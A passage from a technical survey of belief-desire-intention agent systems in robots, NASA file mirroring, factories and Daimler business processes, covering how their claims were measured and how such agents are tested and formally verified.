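The check had to be fast enough to run on every request. With 20 yes-or-no facts about the robot, there are more than a million possible combinations, too many to list by hand. LAAS compiled its rules into a structure similar to a binary decision diagram, which works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Each fact comes up at most once, so a check on 20 facts takes at most 20 questions. The time for a check therefore has a fixed limit, unlike the time PRS might spend on deliberation.

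The checker made the robot less dependent on a perfect plan library, since it could block unsafe commands from a bad plan. It could not ensure that the robot chose well, and it enforced only the rules that people had written. It also relied on the modules for the robot's state, so a wrong report could cause errors in both the checker and PRS. Refusing a command is safer for a ground robot, which can usually stand still, than for an aircraft, which has to keep flying. A checker on an aircraft would need to replace the refused command with a safe one.

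In *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues continued this work by rebuilding the LAAS architecture on BIP, a framework for designing software from components, so that robots working close to people would meet explicit safety and timing requirements.

| System | Grade reached | Authority to act | What was measured | Who measured it | What became of it |
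|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated wingman | Laboratory simulator | The pilot, by assembling tactics | No results found | Not found | Later history not found |
| Codarra Avatar | Operational action, in test flights only | The agent chose a waypoint; ground control flew the climb | Whether the agent could redirect the aircraft | DSTO and the supplier | Two-aircraft tests planned; no results found |
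| Agent Oriented Software's part in ASTRAEA | Simulator; level of detail not found | A commander and a pilot set the level of autonomy | No figures found | Not found | Later history not found |
| Rackham (PRS likely) | Operational action, in a public exhibition | The robot, with an attendant responsible for it | Hours, missions and distance | LAAS | Nine stays; later history not found |
| Jason ground vehicle | Operational action, in one short test | The agent | Whether it stopped in the right area | The builders | Later history not found |

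### Faults between the agent and the vehicle

Many of the problems in these systems arise where the agent's beliefs about the vehicle can differ from the vehicle's actual state. The simplest case is an outdated belief. An aircraft flying at 15 metres per second is 30 metres from its recorded position if the record is two seconds old. The autopilot constantly updated the Avatar's agent on position, speed and drift, and the Jason vehicle requested its position after every move.

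Frequent updates do not help if the sensor keeps sending the same outdated value. If the Jason vehicle's GPS reading froze halfway, the agent would never believe it had arrived, and the vehicle would keep driving. The usual protection is to store the time of each reading and include a plan for readings that are too old, but the printed program does neither.

An agent's beliefs can also become wrong if it updates them before a command takes effect. The Jason agent deletes its "running" belief just before it sends the stop character. If that character gets lost, the motors stay on while the agent believes the vehicle has stopped. The agent will not detect the error, because its plan for requesting the position applies only while it believes it is running. A better order would be to send the command, watch the position until it stops changing, and then delete the belief.

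The reports from the LAAS modules dealt with part of this problem, because they told PRS when an action had been interrupted so that it could search for another plan. But a module's report is weaker evidence than a reading from a separate sensor, because wheels can turn the right number of times on a slippery floor without moving the robot the right distance. The shuttle application had used separate sensors, the position indicators on each valve.

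Pursuing several intentions at once also causes problems when two of them need the same part of the vehicle. For example, one intention may be to photograph a target to the north while another is to return south because the battery is low. If both send headings to the autopilot and it follows the latest one, the aircraft may turn back and forth until the battery runs out.

Gunetti's design sent all flight orders to the autopilot through a single execution agent. The tool that Reichel and colleagues adopted allowed only the highest-priority task to be active at any moment. This prevented conflicts between tasks but also held up tasks that could safely run together, such as sending a radio report while flying home. The LAAS checker instead tracked which resources were in use, so it would let a guide robot talk while driving and refuse only a second, conflicting use of its wheels.

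## Factories, maintenance and business operations, 1998 to 2015

Agent software entered daily service at NASA's Mission Control in Houston more than twenty years after the first work on shuttle faults. *NASA's OCA Mirroring System* (Sierhuis, Clancey and colleagues, 2009) describes a group of agents that copied files for the International Space Station, a much more modest job than shutting valves.

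A flight controller called the Orbital Communications Adapter (OCA) officer transfers files to and from the station, including schedules, procedures, email, photographs and newspapers. NASA keeps a replica of the station's file system on the ground, and the officer had to copy the relevant files to it, a task the controllers called mirroring. The work involved three unconnected computer networks with different security levels, so the officer carried files between them on a USB stick. The officer then checked that each copy had worked and typed up a log for the next shift.

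The OCA Mirroring System (OCAMS) took over the copying and the logging. Only three of its nine agents were written in Brahms, which Sierhuis and colleagues call a belief-desire-intention language. "BDI-like" is the safer term, because their account covers beliefs and the rules that match them but no separate store of goals. The other six agents were ordinary Java programs that connected OCAMS to programs such as Microsoft Word and the file transfer software. The team's rule of thumb was to write a BDI agent only where there was something to deliberate about, because BDI agents use a lot of computing power.

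### From simulation to service

Brahms began in 1992 as a language for simulating how people work. Computer scientists and ethnographers first spent six months observing the OCA officers and simulating their shifts in Brahms. Over the next three months, they designed the agents and added them to the simulation, using the 3,843 files that had gone up or down in November 2006. The officers checked the simulated timelines against their own experience. Three developers then turned the simulated agents into working software in one month.

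Getting permission to connect the three networks took six months of presentations to engineering boards. OCAMS went into operation on either 26 June or 8 July 2008; Sierhuis and colleagues give both dates.

Mirroring by hand took about 6 percent of the officer's shift, and the simulation predicted that OCAMS would reduce this to 0.4 percent. After five months of use, the team reported an actual figure of 1.24 percent, a 79 percent reduction. If each of the three daily shifts lasted eight hours, mirroring fell from about 29 minutes a shift to 6, which saved a little over an hour a day.

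The team calculated this result instead of timing the officers. They started from the simulated 0.4 percent and added the work that OCAMS left to people. About 14 percent of the mirrored files had a problem, and 14 percent of the original 6 percent is 0.84 percent, which brings the total to 1.24 percent. As Sierhuis and colleagues state, the calculation assumes that the simulation was right and that a problem file took as long as mirroring a file by hand. The second assumption may understate the remaining work, because finding out why a copy failed can take longer than making one.

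### What the officer still controlled

By 1 December 2008, OCAMS had processed 128,311 files and mirrored 19,711 of them. At a rate of 14 percent, roughly 2,800 of the mirrored files needed the officer's attention. This count includes only problems that were detected. If an agent wrongly decided not to mirror a file, the officer would have had to notice it among more than 100,000 others. The team had also hoped to reduce mistakes, but they gave no error rate for the manual work, so it is unclear whether OCAMS made fewer.

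One agent proposed whether to mirror each file, but the officer made the final decision and could accept the proposal, reverse it or choose to mirror the file by hand. The officer then released a batch of files, and the agents processed it without further approval. When a copy failed, the agents put a message on the officer's screen and in the log. A separate program watched for crashed agents and alerted the officer, who started the recovery.

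The officers had also insisted on being able to return to the manual procedure at any time, partly so that trainees could learn it. This fallback is a major reason a 14 percent problem rate was tolerable. A problem usually meant that someone had to copy a file, whereas the same rate would have been alarming in a system that controlled fuel valves.

All 38 certified officers learned to use OCAMS, and about ten used it regularly. The builders reported that the officers liked it very much, which is plausible because it removed a tedious chore. They also calculated a return on investment but disguised the real costs and savings in the published chart.

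NASA had planned four more releases, one of which would have sent files to the station itself. The agency had a financial reason to continue. Tucker, Khan and Madrid report in *ISS Operations Cost Reductions through Automation of Real-Time Planning Tasks* that managers at Johnson Space Center asked in 2007 for ways to reduce the cost of station operations by 2012. Ejenta, a company that Sierhuis co-founded, now lists the "OCA Management System" among NASA's uses of Brahms. The new name suggests that OCAMS grew beyond mirroring, but no performance figures for later versions have turned up.

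### A broken drill and a late part

In file mirroring, the agents had few alternatives when something went wrong. Factories suit BDI agents better because they often have several machines that can do the same job. Eureka Magazine's *Intelligent agents take control* reports Duncan McFarlane's argument for using agents there. McFarlane, a manufacturing researcher at Cambridge, said that engineers in a conventional factory have to modify the software for planning, scheduling and manufacturing orders when a machine breaks down or a new one arrives.

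A BDI agent can treat the breakdown as a change of belief. Suppose its goal is to get a hole drilled in a metal casing, and it has two plans:

- Use drill A, if A is working.
- Use drill B, which is slower, if B is working.

If drill A breaks during the job, the first plan fails and the agent tries the second through its normal failure handling. For the next casing, the agent does not consider the first plan, because its condition is false. Once a mechanic has repaired the drill and the agent's belief changes, the first plan becomes available again without anyone editing the software.

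A late part needs a different response, because nothing has failed. If a pump is waiting for its seal, the agent can suspend that intention and assemble another pump whose parts have all arrived. It can resume work on the first pump when it receives a message that the seal has arrived. The plan library might also include a plan for fitting the seal last, or one for asking a supervisor once the delay exceeds a day.

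These methods depend on someone having written alternative plans that allow for any changes the first plan has already made. For example, if the plan for drill B is written for an undrilled casing, B may start a second hole slightly to one side of the first.

Alternative plans also cannot add capacity. If each drill handles 20 casings an hour and the factory needs 30, drill B falls behind by 10 an hour when drill A breaks, so a two-hour breakdown leaves 20 casings waiting. After the repair, the two drills together can handle 10 more casings an hour than the factory needs, so clearing the queue takes another two hours. The agents keep the line moving, but some orders will still be late. If every casing has its own agent, the agents may also all switch to drill B at once, so they need some way to coordinate.

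Jarvis, McFarlane and colleagues addressed coordination in *A team-based approach to robotic assembly cell control*. They modelled a manufacturing system as "holons", components that have their own identity but belong to a larger whole. Each holon listed the services it provided and those it needed from others. A drill, for instance, would provide drilling and need a robot to load it. If the drill broke, the cell would look for another holon that provided drilling.

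The book *Holonic Execution*, by Jarvis, Jarvis and Rönnquist, traces the idea to a 1990 proposal by Suda and to the Holonic Manufacturing Systems project, which ran from 1993 to 2004. The assembly cell very probably used JACK. Ralph Rönnquist, who co-wrote both works, had earlier helped develop JACK at Agent Oriented Software, and the cell's team-based design matches one of JACK's main features.

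No figures have been found for the cell's output, its stoppages or the breakdowns it recovered from, and nothing indicates that a commercial factory installed the system. A convincing test would have been to switch off a machine without warning and compare the lost output with the loss in the same cell under conventional control.

### Engineering changes at Daimler

Office procedures can also stall when one step goes wrong. At Daimler, the German carmaker, staff had to document every proposed change to a car and evaluate its cost, feasibility and legality before deciding whether to make it. This was too slow for minor changes such as software bug fixes, so these followed shorter "light processes". More than a quarter of all changes already followed one, but Daimler had to wait for its software supplier to program each new variant of the procedure.

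In *BDI-Agents for Agile Goal-Oriented Business Processes* (2008), Burmeister, Arnold and colleagues tried to replace business process variants with a single model, in which an agent would pick the steps that suited each change. Three of the four authors worked for Daimler companies and the fourth for Whitestein Technologies, the Swiss firm that supplied the software.

The team interviewed Daimler's experts and asked what the process had to achieve before asking how they carried it out. The team identified five main goals: to initiate a change, describe it, evaluate it, decide on it and implement it. After a feasibility study that began in 2005, the team built a prototype in about three months. The model had 60 goals to achieve, 85 plans and about 100 variables describing the situation.

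One goal was to establish who was responsible for a change. The agent selected a plan for this goal based on whether the person who started the change had already taken responsibility for it, which part of the organisation the person belonged to, and whether the change had a leading car series. The agent then guided the change through the process on that person's behalf and collected information from other staff through web forms.

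The model also had ten "maintain goals", conditions that should stay true throughout. For the one concerning the deadline, the agent kept recalculating when the process would finish, and if the expected date was too late, it adopted a plan to deal with the delay. A conventional program would have detected the delay only if somebody had put a check at the right step.

People who had not worked on the earlier version learned the approach fairly easily and built the goal hierarchy quickly. Writing the plans and keeping their conditions consistent took much more effort. Changing one widely used variable could activate many goals, start several plans and cause the agent to skip other goals. Some plans switched goals on or off through settings that did not appear in the goal diagram.

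The team tested ten scenarios, including some that Daimler's existing system could not handle, and found that testing took noticeably more effort as the model grew. Even if each of the 100 variables had only two values, there would be more than 10^30 combinations. Most could never occur or would make no difference, but people cannot easily work out by hand which ones matter. Burmeister and colleagues wanted tools for analysing these dependencies and for automatic testing.

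The feasibility study had used the research language Jadex. When the team moved the model to Whitestein's product, parts of it behaved differently because the two platforms had different rules for conditions and maintain goals. A company that changes its BDI platform may therefore have to retest its whole plan library, even if it hasn't changed any plans.

Burmeister and colleagues gave no figures on whether changes went through faster. Whitestein Technologies later announced that Daimler had chosen its software for managing engineering changes, but the press release describes the product's capabilities and gives no operating results. Research at Daimler also continued in *Go4Flex*, where Braubach and Burmeister took up goal-oriented modelling because the company's usual process diagrams were inadequate for some processes. It remains unclear how widely Daimler used the finished system, or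 for how long.

### The 350 percent claim

Burmeister and colleagues considered Michael Georgeff's work the closest to their own among earlier work on business processes. Georgeff had applied BDI agents to business in a commercial platform called Agentis. Staff at Agentis Software, which sold the platform, published a much-quoted estimate of the productivity gain from BDI development. In *Making a Strong Business Case for Multiagent Technology*, Benfield, Hendrickson and Galanti (2006) claimed that BDI agents made developers of complex business applications 350 percent more productive on average, and over 500 percent more productive for Java coding alone.

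A gain of 350 percent means that a team does four and a half times as much work in the same time, so a 45-week project would take 10 weeks. Faster coding is unlikely to account for all of this. Even if the agents had eliminated coding, the project would have shrunk to 10 weeks only if coding had originally taken 35 of the 45 weeks, or 78 percent. In large business systems, requirements, design and testing usually take much more than 10 weeks out of 45. The claim therefore implies that these stages also became much faster, but testing was one of the main difficulties at Daimler.

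It is unclear how many projects the average covers, how the company selected them, or what the comparison was based on. No independent replication has been found. In a fair trial, two equally skilled teams would work from the same specification, one using agents and the other using conventional tools, and the results would include the time spent learning the platform and correcting faults after delivery. Customers rarely pay for the same system twice, so such comparisons often set an actual project against an estimate of what the alternative would have cost, and a vendor has an interest in a high estimate.

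The result also depends on which stages of a project are counted. Three people programmed OCAMS in a month, which suggests high productivity, but nine months of observation, design and simulation came first, and the network approvals took six months. Even if the programming had taken no time, NASA would have received the system only a month earlier.

BDI development may still be faster for suitable problems. Programmers can add plans separately, as in the air combat models, and Daimler's team liked that they could run a changed model immediately. These are good reasons to expect some gain, but they do not support a figure as precise as 350 percent.

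### Are Aerogility's agents BDI agents?

Aerogility, a British company, sells software that helps aerospace and defence firms schedule aircraft and plan their maintenance. The University of Southampton's *Applications of agent technology* lists several customers. BAE Systems had used the software since 2006 for fleets including the Tornado and Typhoon. Sikorsky licensed it in 2009 for the S-92 helicopter. In 2012, Lockheed Martin licensed it for the F-22 and F-35, and Boeing licensed it for Britain's Chinooks.

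The University of Southampton describes Aerogility as using algorithms for negotiation in a market. For example, an agent for each aircraft might bid for hangar space, which would go to the highest bidder. Such agents need a way to set bids but not a plan library or intentions, and the university mentions neither of these. Aerogility may be a success for agents in general, but its agents are apparently not BDI agents, so it should not count as adoption of the BDI approach.

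Southampton wrote the account to show the impact of its own research, and the source it named for Aerogility's sales was the company itself. BAE Systems gave Aerogility an award in 2007 for helping the planners of the Tornado fleet, which is better evidence that the customer found the software useful. The contract for maintaining that fleet was worth about £1.5 billion, but that figure does not measure how much the software saved.

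| System | Grade reached | Authority to act | What was measured | Who measured it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCAMS | Operational action | Agents copied the files; the officer released each batch and could override any decision | Files processed, share with problems, estimated time saved | The builders | In service from 2008, with more releases planned; end date not found |
| JACK in robotic assembly (JACK likely) | Experimental cell; exact grade not found | Not found | No results found | Not found | No commercial installation found |
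| Daimler engineering changes | Prototype tested on ten scenarios | The agent guided the process for the person responsible | Size of the model; experience of building and testing it | Daimler and the supplier | Daimler chose the supplier's product; later use unclear |
| Aerogility (apparently not BDI) | Operational advice to people | Fleet planners | No performance figures found | Not found | Licensed for several fleets by 2012 |

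### Why few prototypes became products

Munroe, Miller and colleagues (2006) studied nine commercial agent projects in *Crossing the agent technology chasm*, including the CoJACK work on simulated soldiers. "Chasm" is a marketing term for the gap between enthusiasts, who buy a new technology because they believe in its future, and most companies, which first want to see what it costs and earns. Munroe and colleagues thought agents were stuck in this gap.

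Munroe and colleagues interviewed people at the companies that built the systems, and chose cases that had found a customer or at least reached a demonstration. Their study covers the obstacles that fairly successful projects met but omits projects that those obstacles stopped, so it cannot show which obstacles did the most damage.

Integration with existing software was one obstacle because customers worried about the security of their data and the stability of their systems. Most of the simulation and planning agents therefore only read from company databases and advised people. In a project for an insurance company, the Dutch firm Acklin connected agents to the office systems through a buffer. The insurer's IT department built the connecting program, so the department could control what the agents accessed. The same concern led to the six months of hearings over OCAMS, which suggests that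 getting permission to connect an agent can take far longer than programming it.

Projects also needed skills that customers did not have. On one crisis management system, the developers spent considerable time and money learning the agent frameworks. Non-experts who tried CoJACK had trouble writing accurate tactics and working out why the agents behaved as they did. The difficulty came from the number of inferences and interactions, which users could not see by reading the plans one by one.

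Plan libraries also depend on workers explaining how they do their jobs, which they may not know themselves or may not have told their managers. At a factory that made cardboard boxes, operators had been changing customers' delivery dates based on their experience of how orders fluctuated. Management did not know until the stock levels in a simulation differed from the real ones. A BDI agent built from the official procedures would have missed what the operators had learned.

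Emphasising agents could also make clients trust a product less. Almende, which sold a system for routing calls to the right person, found that clients grew wary when it emphasised its agents' autonomy, because they thought they would be unable to predict or control the software. Whitestein found that talking too much about agents made its product seem experimental. Almende's agents were very simple. For example, one agent chose who should answer a call, and one of its four methods was to pick an available person at random.

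Buyers therefore relied heavily on reputation. When the British Ministry of Defence chose a supplier for the CoJACK project, the technical side of the bids was evaluated by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, which already had an agreement with Agent Oriented Software to use JACK. The company's record was a legitimate reason to choose it, but a new supplier without such connections would have found it hard to compete.

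Simpler methods were often good enough. Munroe and colleagues conceded that some of their cases might have worked with simpler technology than agents. They thought agents were most valuable where several parties made decisions or had conflicting information and goals. Burmeister and colleagues acknowledged that Daimler could have implemented its goal-oriented process without an agent platform. By then, web services and standard Java server software could also connect company systems, and many more programmers knew how to use them.

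Another disadvantage for BDI agents was that even their supporters used them sparingly in agent projects. *Workflow Agents vs. Expert Systems* (2008) places OCAMS, its main example, in a line of work going back to the expert systems of the 1980s. Most of the agents in the finished OCAMS system were still plain Java. A company that needs BDI reasoning in only a third of its agents may write that third in Java as well to avoid buying and learning another platform.

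Later counts found more agents in use but did not show how many were BDI agents. Müller and Fischer (2014), in *Application Impact of Multi-Agent Systems and Technologies*, surveyed about 150 agent applications and classed fewer than a third as mature. Their survey covered agents of every kind, so the result is not a success rate for the BDI approach. Surveys can also miss systems because vendors had learned to talk less about agents. A company may buy transport planning software without being told that it contains agents.

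## Testing and proving what an agent will do, 2000 to 2026

Daimler's team could read all 85 plans in its model and still had trouble predicting what the whole model would do. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) counted the possible behaviours of BDI programs and found that failure handling multiplies them far more than they had expected. A written plan describes one way to achieve a goal, but not which other plans may have failed before it starts or what state they left behind. An expert can therefore approve every plan in a library without considering most of the sequences in which the agent might use them.

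### Six runs from two one-step plans

An agent might have one goal and two plans for achieving it. One plan consists of action a and the other of action b, and either action can succeed or fail. Without failure handling, the agent tries one plan and stops, so there are four possible runs: a succeeds, a fails, b succeeds or b fails. Two of them achieve the goal.

With failure handling, the agent tries the other plan after a failure, which gives six runs:

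- a succeeds
- b succeeds
- a fails, then b succeeds
- b fails, then a succeeds
- a fails, then b fails
- b fails, then a fails

Four runs now achieve the goal, and two still fail. Winikoff and Cranefield programmed this case in JACK, forced the agent through every combination of choices and outcomes, and got the same six runs.

The numbers grow quickly once plans contain subgoals. Suppose each of the two plans consists of an action, a subgoal and another action, and each subgoal has two one-step plans of its own. The whole library contains only eight actions. Each of the larger plans can succeed in 4 ways, because its subgoal can. It can fail in 7 ways:

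- The opening action fails (1 way).
- The subgoal fails (2 ways).
- The subgoal succeeds, but the closing action fails (4 ways).

The agent can start with either plan. It achieves the main goal if that plan succeeds (2 × 4 = 8 runs) or if that plan fails and the other succeeds (2 × 7 × 4 = 56 runs). It fails only if both plans fail (2 × 7 × 7 = 98 runs). The total is 162 runs, and JACK again produced exactly these. Without failure handling there would be 14 runs.

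### Trillions of runs

Winikoff and Cranefield derived formulas for larger libraries in which every goal has the same number of plans and every plan above the lowest level has the same number of subgoals. Four of their cases show the growth:

| Goals | Actions in the library | Successful runs without failure handling | Successful runs with it | Failed runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 62 | 128 | 6.3 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
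| 91 | 363 | 1.6 million | 1.0 × 10^107 | 2.6 × 10^107 |
| 259 | 776 | 1.1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^157 | 7.2 × 10^157 |
| 157 | 627 | 10.5 billion | 3.1 × 10^184 | 7.8 × 10^184 |

A computer running a thousand tests a second would need nearly 800 years to cover the smallest of these libraries. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and a typical one has far fewer.

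Ignoring runs in which more than a tenth of the actions fail still leaves more than 10^47 successful runs in the library with 363 actions.

Real programs are less regular than these, so Winikoff and Cranefield also counted the runs in Daimler's model, which Daimler's team had tested with ten scenarios. They used the published goal diagram, which shows 57 goals, although the accompanying text mentions 60. Without failure handling, the model has 294,912 successful runs. With failure handling and only one action in each plan, it has about 970 billion successful runs and 630 billion failed ones. With four actions in each plan, the total exceeds 10^21.

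These figures probably overstate the problem. The formulas treat all the plans under a goal as applicable, so the agent may try them in any order. In many plan libraries, however, the plans' conditions exclude one another. If one plan applies only when the engineer who proposed a change has taken responsibility for it, and another only when the engineer has not, the agent will rarely try both. Winikoff and Cranefield worked from the structure of Daimler's model without running it, so they could not measure how many of the runs could occur. On the other hand, they assumed that each of Daimler's plans was a simple list of actions, when some contained further decisions.

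Turning off failure handling would reduce the count, but it would also remove much of the benefit of a BDI agent. Suppose a plan library has three plans for each goal, three subgoals in each plan and three levels of goals, and every action has a 5 percent chance of failing. The main goal then fails 72 percent of the time without failure handling and 0.81 percent of the time with it. This calculation assumes that actions fail independently. If two alternative plans rely on the same broken sensor, both are likely to fail, and the real improvement will be smaller.

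### How many tests are enough

Winikoff and Cranefield's standard requires a test for every path through the program. Software engineers often use a weaker standard, branch coverage, which requires the tests to follow each branch at least once but not in every combination. Winikoff (2017) repeated the analysis with branch coverage in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* and found that the same four libraries needed between 141 and 10,777 tests, which an automated system could manage.

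Branch coverage also changes the comparison with conventional software. BDI programs were harder to test in most cases, but not all. The smallest library needs 141 tests, while a conventional program of the same size with a realistic number of exception handlers needs at most 122. In the library with 776 actions, the BDI program needs 1,585 tests, while the conventional one could need up to 6,940.

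Branch coverage, the weaker standard, is a poor fit for an agent whose actions change the world. A test may show that a backup plan works after the first plan fails at its opening step, but this gives little reason to expect the backup to work if the first plan fails later, for example after venting a fuel tank. Winikoff acknowledged that there are arguments for testing every path in systems whose history matters, and described branch coverage as a minimum.

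To judge a test result, testers also need a written statement of what the agent should do, because the agent's own record of success is not enough. An agent can achieve its goal and still do the wrong thing, as in Winikoff and Cranefield's example of a traffic controller that successfully turns every light at a junction green. It can also fail to achieve its goal while behaving correctly, for instance when an accident has closed the only bridge to its destination. In *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (2022), Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues built their tests from such statements and found requirements that one application did not meet.

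### How a model checker searches an agent

Model checking searches every state that a program can reach, so it does not depend on choosing good tests. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) to check BDI agents this way in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013). A group at the University of Liverpool developed AJPF, which can check agents written in Gwendolen, the group's own BDI language, and in other languages whose interpreters are built with the same toolkit.

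AJPF runs the agent's actual program, so engineers do not have to write a separate model of the agent, which might contain different mistakes. They do not need a detailed model of the outside world either. They list the inputs the agent can receive, and the tool tries every combination.

One of Dennis and colleagues' examples is a robot that searches a collapsed building for trapped people. They simplified the building to a grid of squares. A property for this robot is that if it believes it has found a person, then eventually it either believes the person is free or intends to free them. In logical notation:

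B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

Here B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends", ◇ means "at some point from now on" and ∨ means "or". AJPF counts the robot as intending to free someone only if it has that goal and has selected a plan for it. Checking the property can therefore reveal a gap in the plan library, because a robot with the goal but no usable plan would violate the property.

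During the search, AJPF reaches points where the program could continue in different ways, such as when either of two agents could act next. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes how the tool follows one path to its end, then backtracks to the last such point and follows another.

If the agent has ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,024 combinations each time it reads them, and more than a billion possible sequences after three readings. If two sequences leave the whole system in the same state, including the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, the tool recognises this and continues the search from only one of them. A set of tests can't save work this way, because each test has to run from the beginning.

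If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds for every run of that program with those inputs. If it finds one, it returns the run that caused it, which a programmer can follow step by step. Since the tool combines inputs freely, this run may be physically impossible, such as one where the robot senses the same person in two places. The engineers can then add an assumption that rules it out. Dennis and colleagues wanted such assumptions to be visible to anyone who relies on the proof, because even the people who build a detailed model of the world can overlook the assumptions in it.

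On a large program, the search may run out of time or memory before it reaches either result. In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield still considered formal methods unready for industrial agent systems. They noted that an early study of model checking for BDI programs had left out failure handling, which adds most of the runs.

### An aircraft and a platoon of cars

An uncrewed aircraft that relies entirely on a pilot on the ground endangers others if the radio link fails. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, gave this as a reason for letting the aircraft make some decisions itself. They then needed evidence that the aircraft would decide as a competent pilot would.

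In a later paper, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked an agent against properties based on the Rules of the Air and on airmanship, the good practice expected of pilots. For example, the Rules of the Air require two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. The corresponding property is stated in terms of the agent's beliefs: whenever it believes that another aircraft is approaching head-on, it turns right.

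The group combined the proof with flight simulation, which can reveal problems that the proved property doesn't cover. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at 50 metres per second each, and the agent's sensor has a range of 800 metres. They will meet 8 seconds after the sensor detects the other aircraft. If the agent's aircraft needs 10 seconds to turn far enough, they will collide even if the agent always makes the right choice. A simulator with realistic speeds and turning rates would show this, but only if someone included the case.

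A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) examined a design in which each vehicle has ordinary controllers for its movement and a BDI agent for decisions such as joining or leaving the line. A typical property to check is that a vehicle never starts to join before it believes it has permission. AJPF can check such properties because they concern one agent's decisions.

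Some of these checks took 12 hours. A proof applies only to the version of the program that the tool searched, so such times matter for maintenance. If ten properties took 12 hours each, a single computer would need five days to check them all again after somebody changed a plan. AJPF was too slow to check the platoon as a whole, and it cannot verify timing at all. (The limit on reaction time that the builders of PRS had proved was the reverse, since it covered timing but not the agent's choices.)

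The researchers therefore used AJPF to check each agent's decisions, and wrote a simplified version of the agent for Uppaal, a model checker that handles time, to check how the vehicles behaved together. This division made the problem manageable but weakened one of AJPF's main advantages, because the Uppaal results apply to the simplified version and not directly to the program that would run in the vehicle. If the simplification left out a relevant step, the timing proof could be correct and still not apply to the real agent. The researchers planned to reduce this risk by having AJPF generate the simplified version automatically.

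*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added reasoning about space on the road. A vehicle's "reservation" is the space it needs to operate safely. Before changing lane, the vehicle makes a "claim" on space in the new lane, and it converts the claim into a reservation only if it decides the change is safe. Reasoning about space covers dangers that checking an agent's decisions and timing could miss, such as two vehicles moving into the same gap.

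| System | Grade reached | Authority to act | What was measured | Who measured it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed-aircraft agent | Flight simulator; level of detail not found | The agent, inside the simulation | Whether the agent's decisions met properties based on the Rules of the Air; number of properties, state counts and run times not found | The developers | A proof of concept; later use unclear |
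| Vehicle platoon | Not found | Each vehicle's agent, under the design | Agents' decisions, with up to 12 hours reported for some properties; platoon timing in a separate model; state counts not found | The developers | Extended in 2018 to cover road space; later use unclear |

### Correct choices based on false beliefs

Engineers would like to prove that nothing bad ever happens. With □ for "always" and ¬ for "not", this is:

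□ ¬bad

No tool can prove this for a machine in the real world without a complete and accurate model of everything the machine might meet. Dennis and colleagues replaced it with a weaker statement:

□ B ¬bad

This means the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Together with properties about the agent's actions, this supports the conclusion that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. The search does not check whether the agent's belief is true.

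For example, if the rescue robot's sensor for detecting people has failed, the robot still satisfies the property about freeing them, because it never believes that it has found anyone.

The robot's published program also contains a less obvious example. When the robot finds nobody in a square, it uses this plan:

- Triggering event: the goal of leaving the area.
- Condition: the robot believes it is in a certain square, has no belief that a person is there, and believes that another square is still unchecked.
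- Body: record the current square as empty, record the new square as its position, and move there.

As printed, the plan changes the robot's recorded position before the robot moves. If the robot then gets stuck on rubble, it believes it is in the next square, detects nobody from where it is standing, and records the next square as empty too. Unless something corrects the recorded position, the robot may finish the search without leaving the first square. Dennis and colleagues offered the program as a simplified illustration, not as software for a real rescue. However, the Jason ground vehicle made a similar mistake when it recorded itself as stopped before sending the command to stop.

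AJPF can find some errors of this kind if engineers check for them. They could let the movement command fail during the search and state a property about the robot's actual position, since the property language can refer to facts about a simulated environment. The proof then depends on how well that environment represents rubble, wheels and sensors, and it covers only the properties the engineers wrote.

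Even with this limit, the proof is useful. If an aircraft with a verified agent turned left in a head-on encounter, investigators could concentrate on the sensors and how their readings became beliefs. Without the proof, they would also have to consider every combination of plans that might have produced the turn.

### Adding simulation, physical tests and monitors

The usual reply to this objection is to combine the proof with other evidence. Simulation can estimate how often the agent's beliefs match the simulated world. Physical tests can check whether the simulator is realistic, for example by comparing a real turn with a simulated one. Neither can cover every case, but they don't have to establish what the agent would choose in every situation, because the proof already does.

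The argument is strongest when the different kinds of evidence are not open to the same mistake. If the engineers forget that some gliders do not broadcast their position, they may leave gliders out of both the list of inputs and the simulator. The proof and the simulation will then agree on a wrong result. A flight test could reveal the error, but only if a glider happened to be there or somebody thought to arrange for one. People who did not design the agent are more likely to think of arranging one, but in both the aircraft and platoon studies the developers did their own checking.

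A run-time monitor can check whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. Suppose the proof assumes that the agent receives a new position every second. The monitor measures the time between updates and, after two seconds without one, can switch the aircraft to a simple fallback, such as a holding pattern. The LAAS checker served a related purpose by blocking requests that would break a safety rule. However, a monitor cannot detect a false belief without an independent source of information.

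*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposed giving the agent itself a model checker to use while it runs. Before operation, software translates a description of the agent into a model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. When the agent has several options, it can use the model to calculate their likely consequences. If one route to a target has a 90 percent chance of success and another has a 95 percent chance, the agent can choose the second.

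This approach handles uncertainty better than most BDI agents do, but it brings back the risk of delay that led Rao and Georgeff to keep theorem provers out of the running agent. A query to a finite model will eventually finish, but perhaps not before the agent has to act, so the agent would need a time limit and a default choice. The answer also depends on the probabilities in the model, and a wrong estimate could make the agent choose the worse route.

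### What regulators could accept

Aviation regulators normally treat the aircraft and the pilot separately, so a manufacturer showing that an aircraft is safe to fly can assume that a qualified crew will operate it. If software makes the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer has to provide evidence about those decisions too. A proof that an agent follows the Rules of the Air is an attempt to provide such evidence, because those rules are part of what a human pilot has to know.

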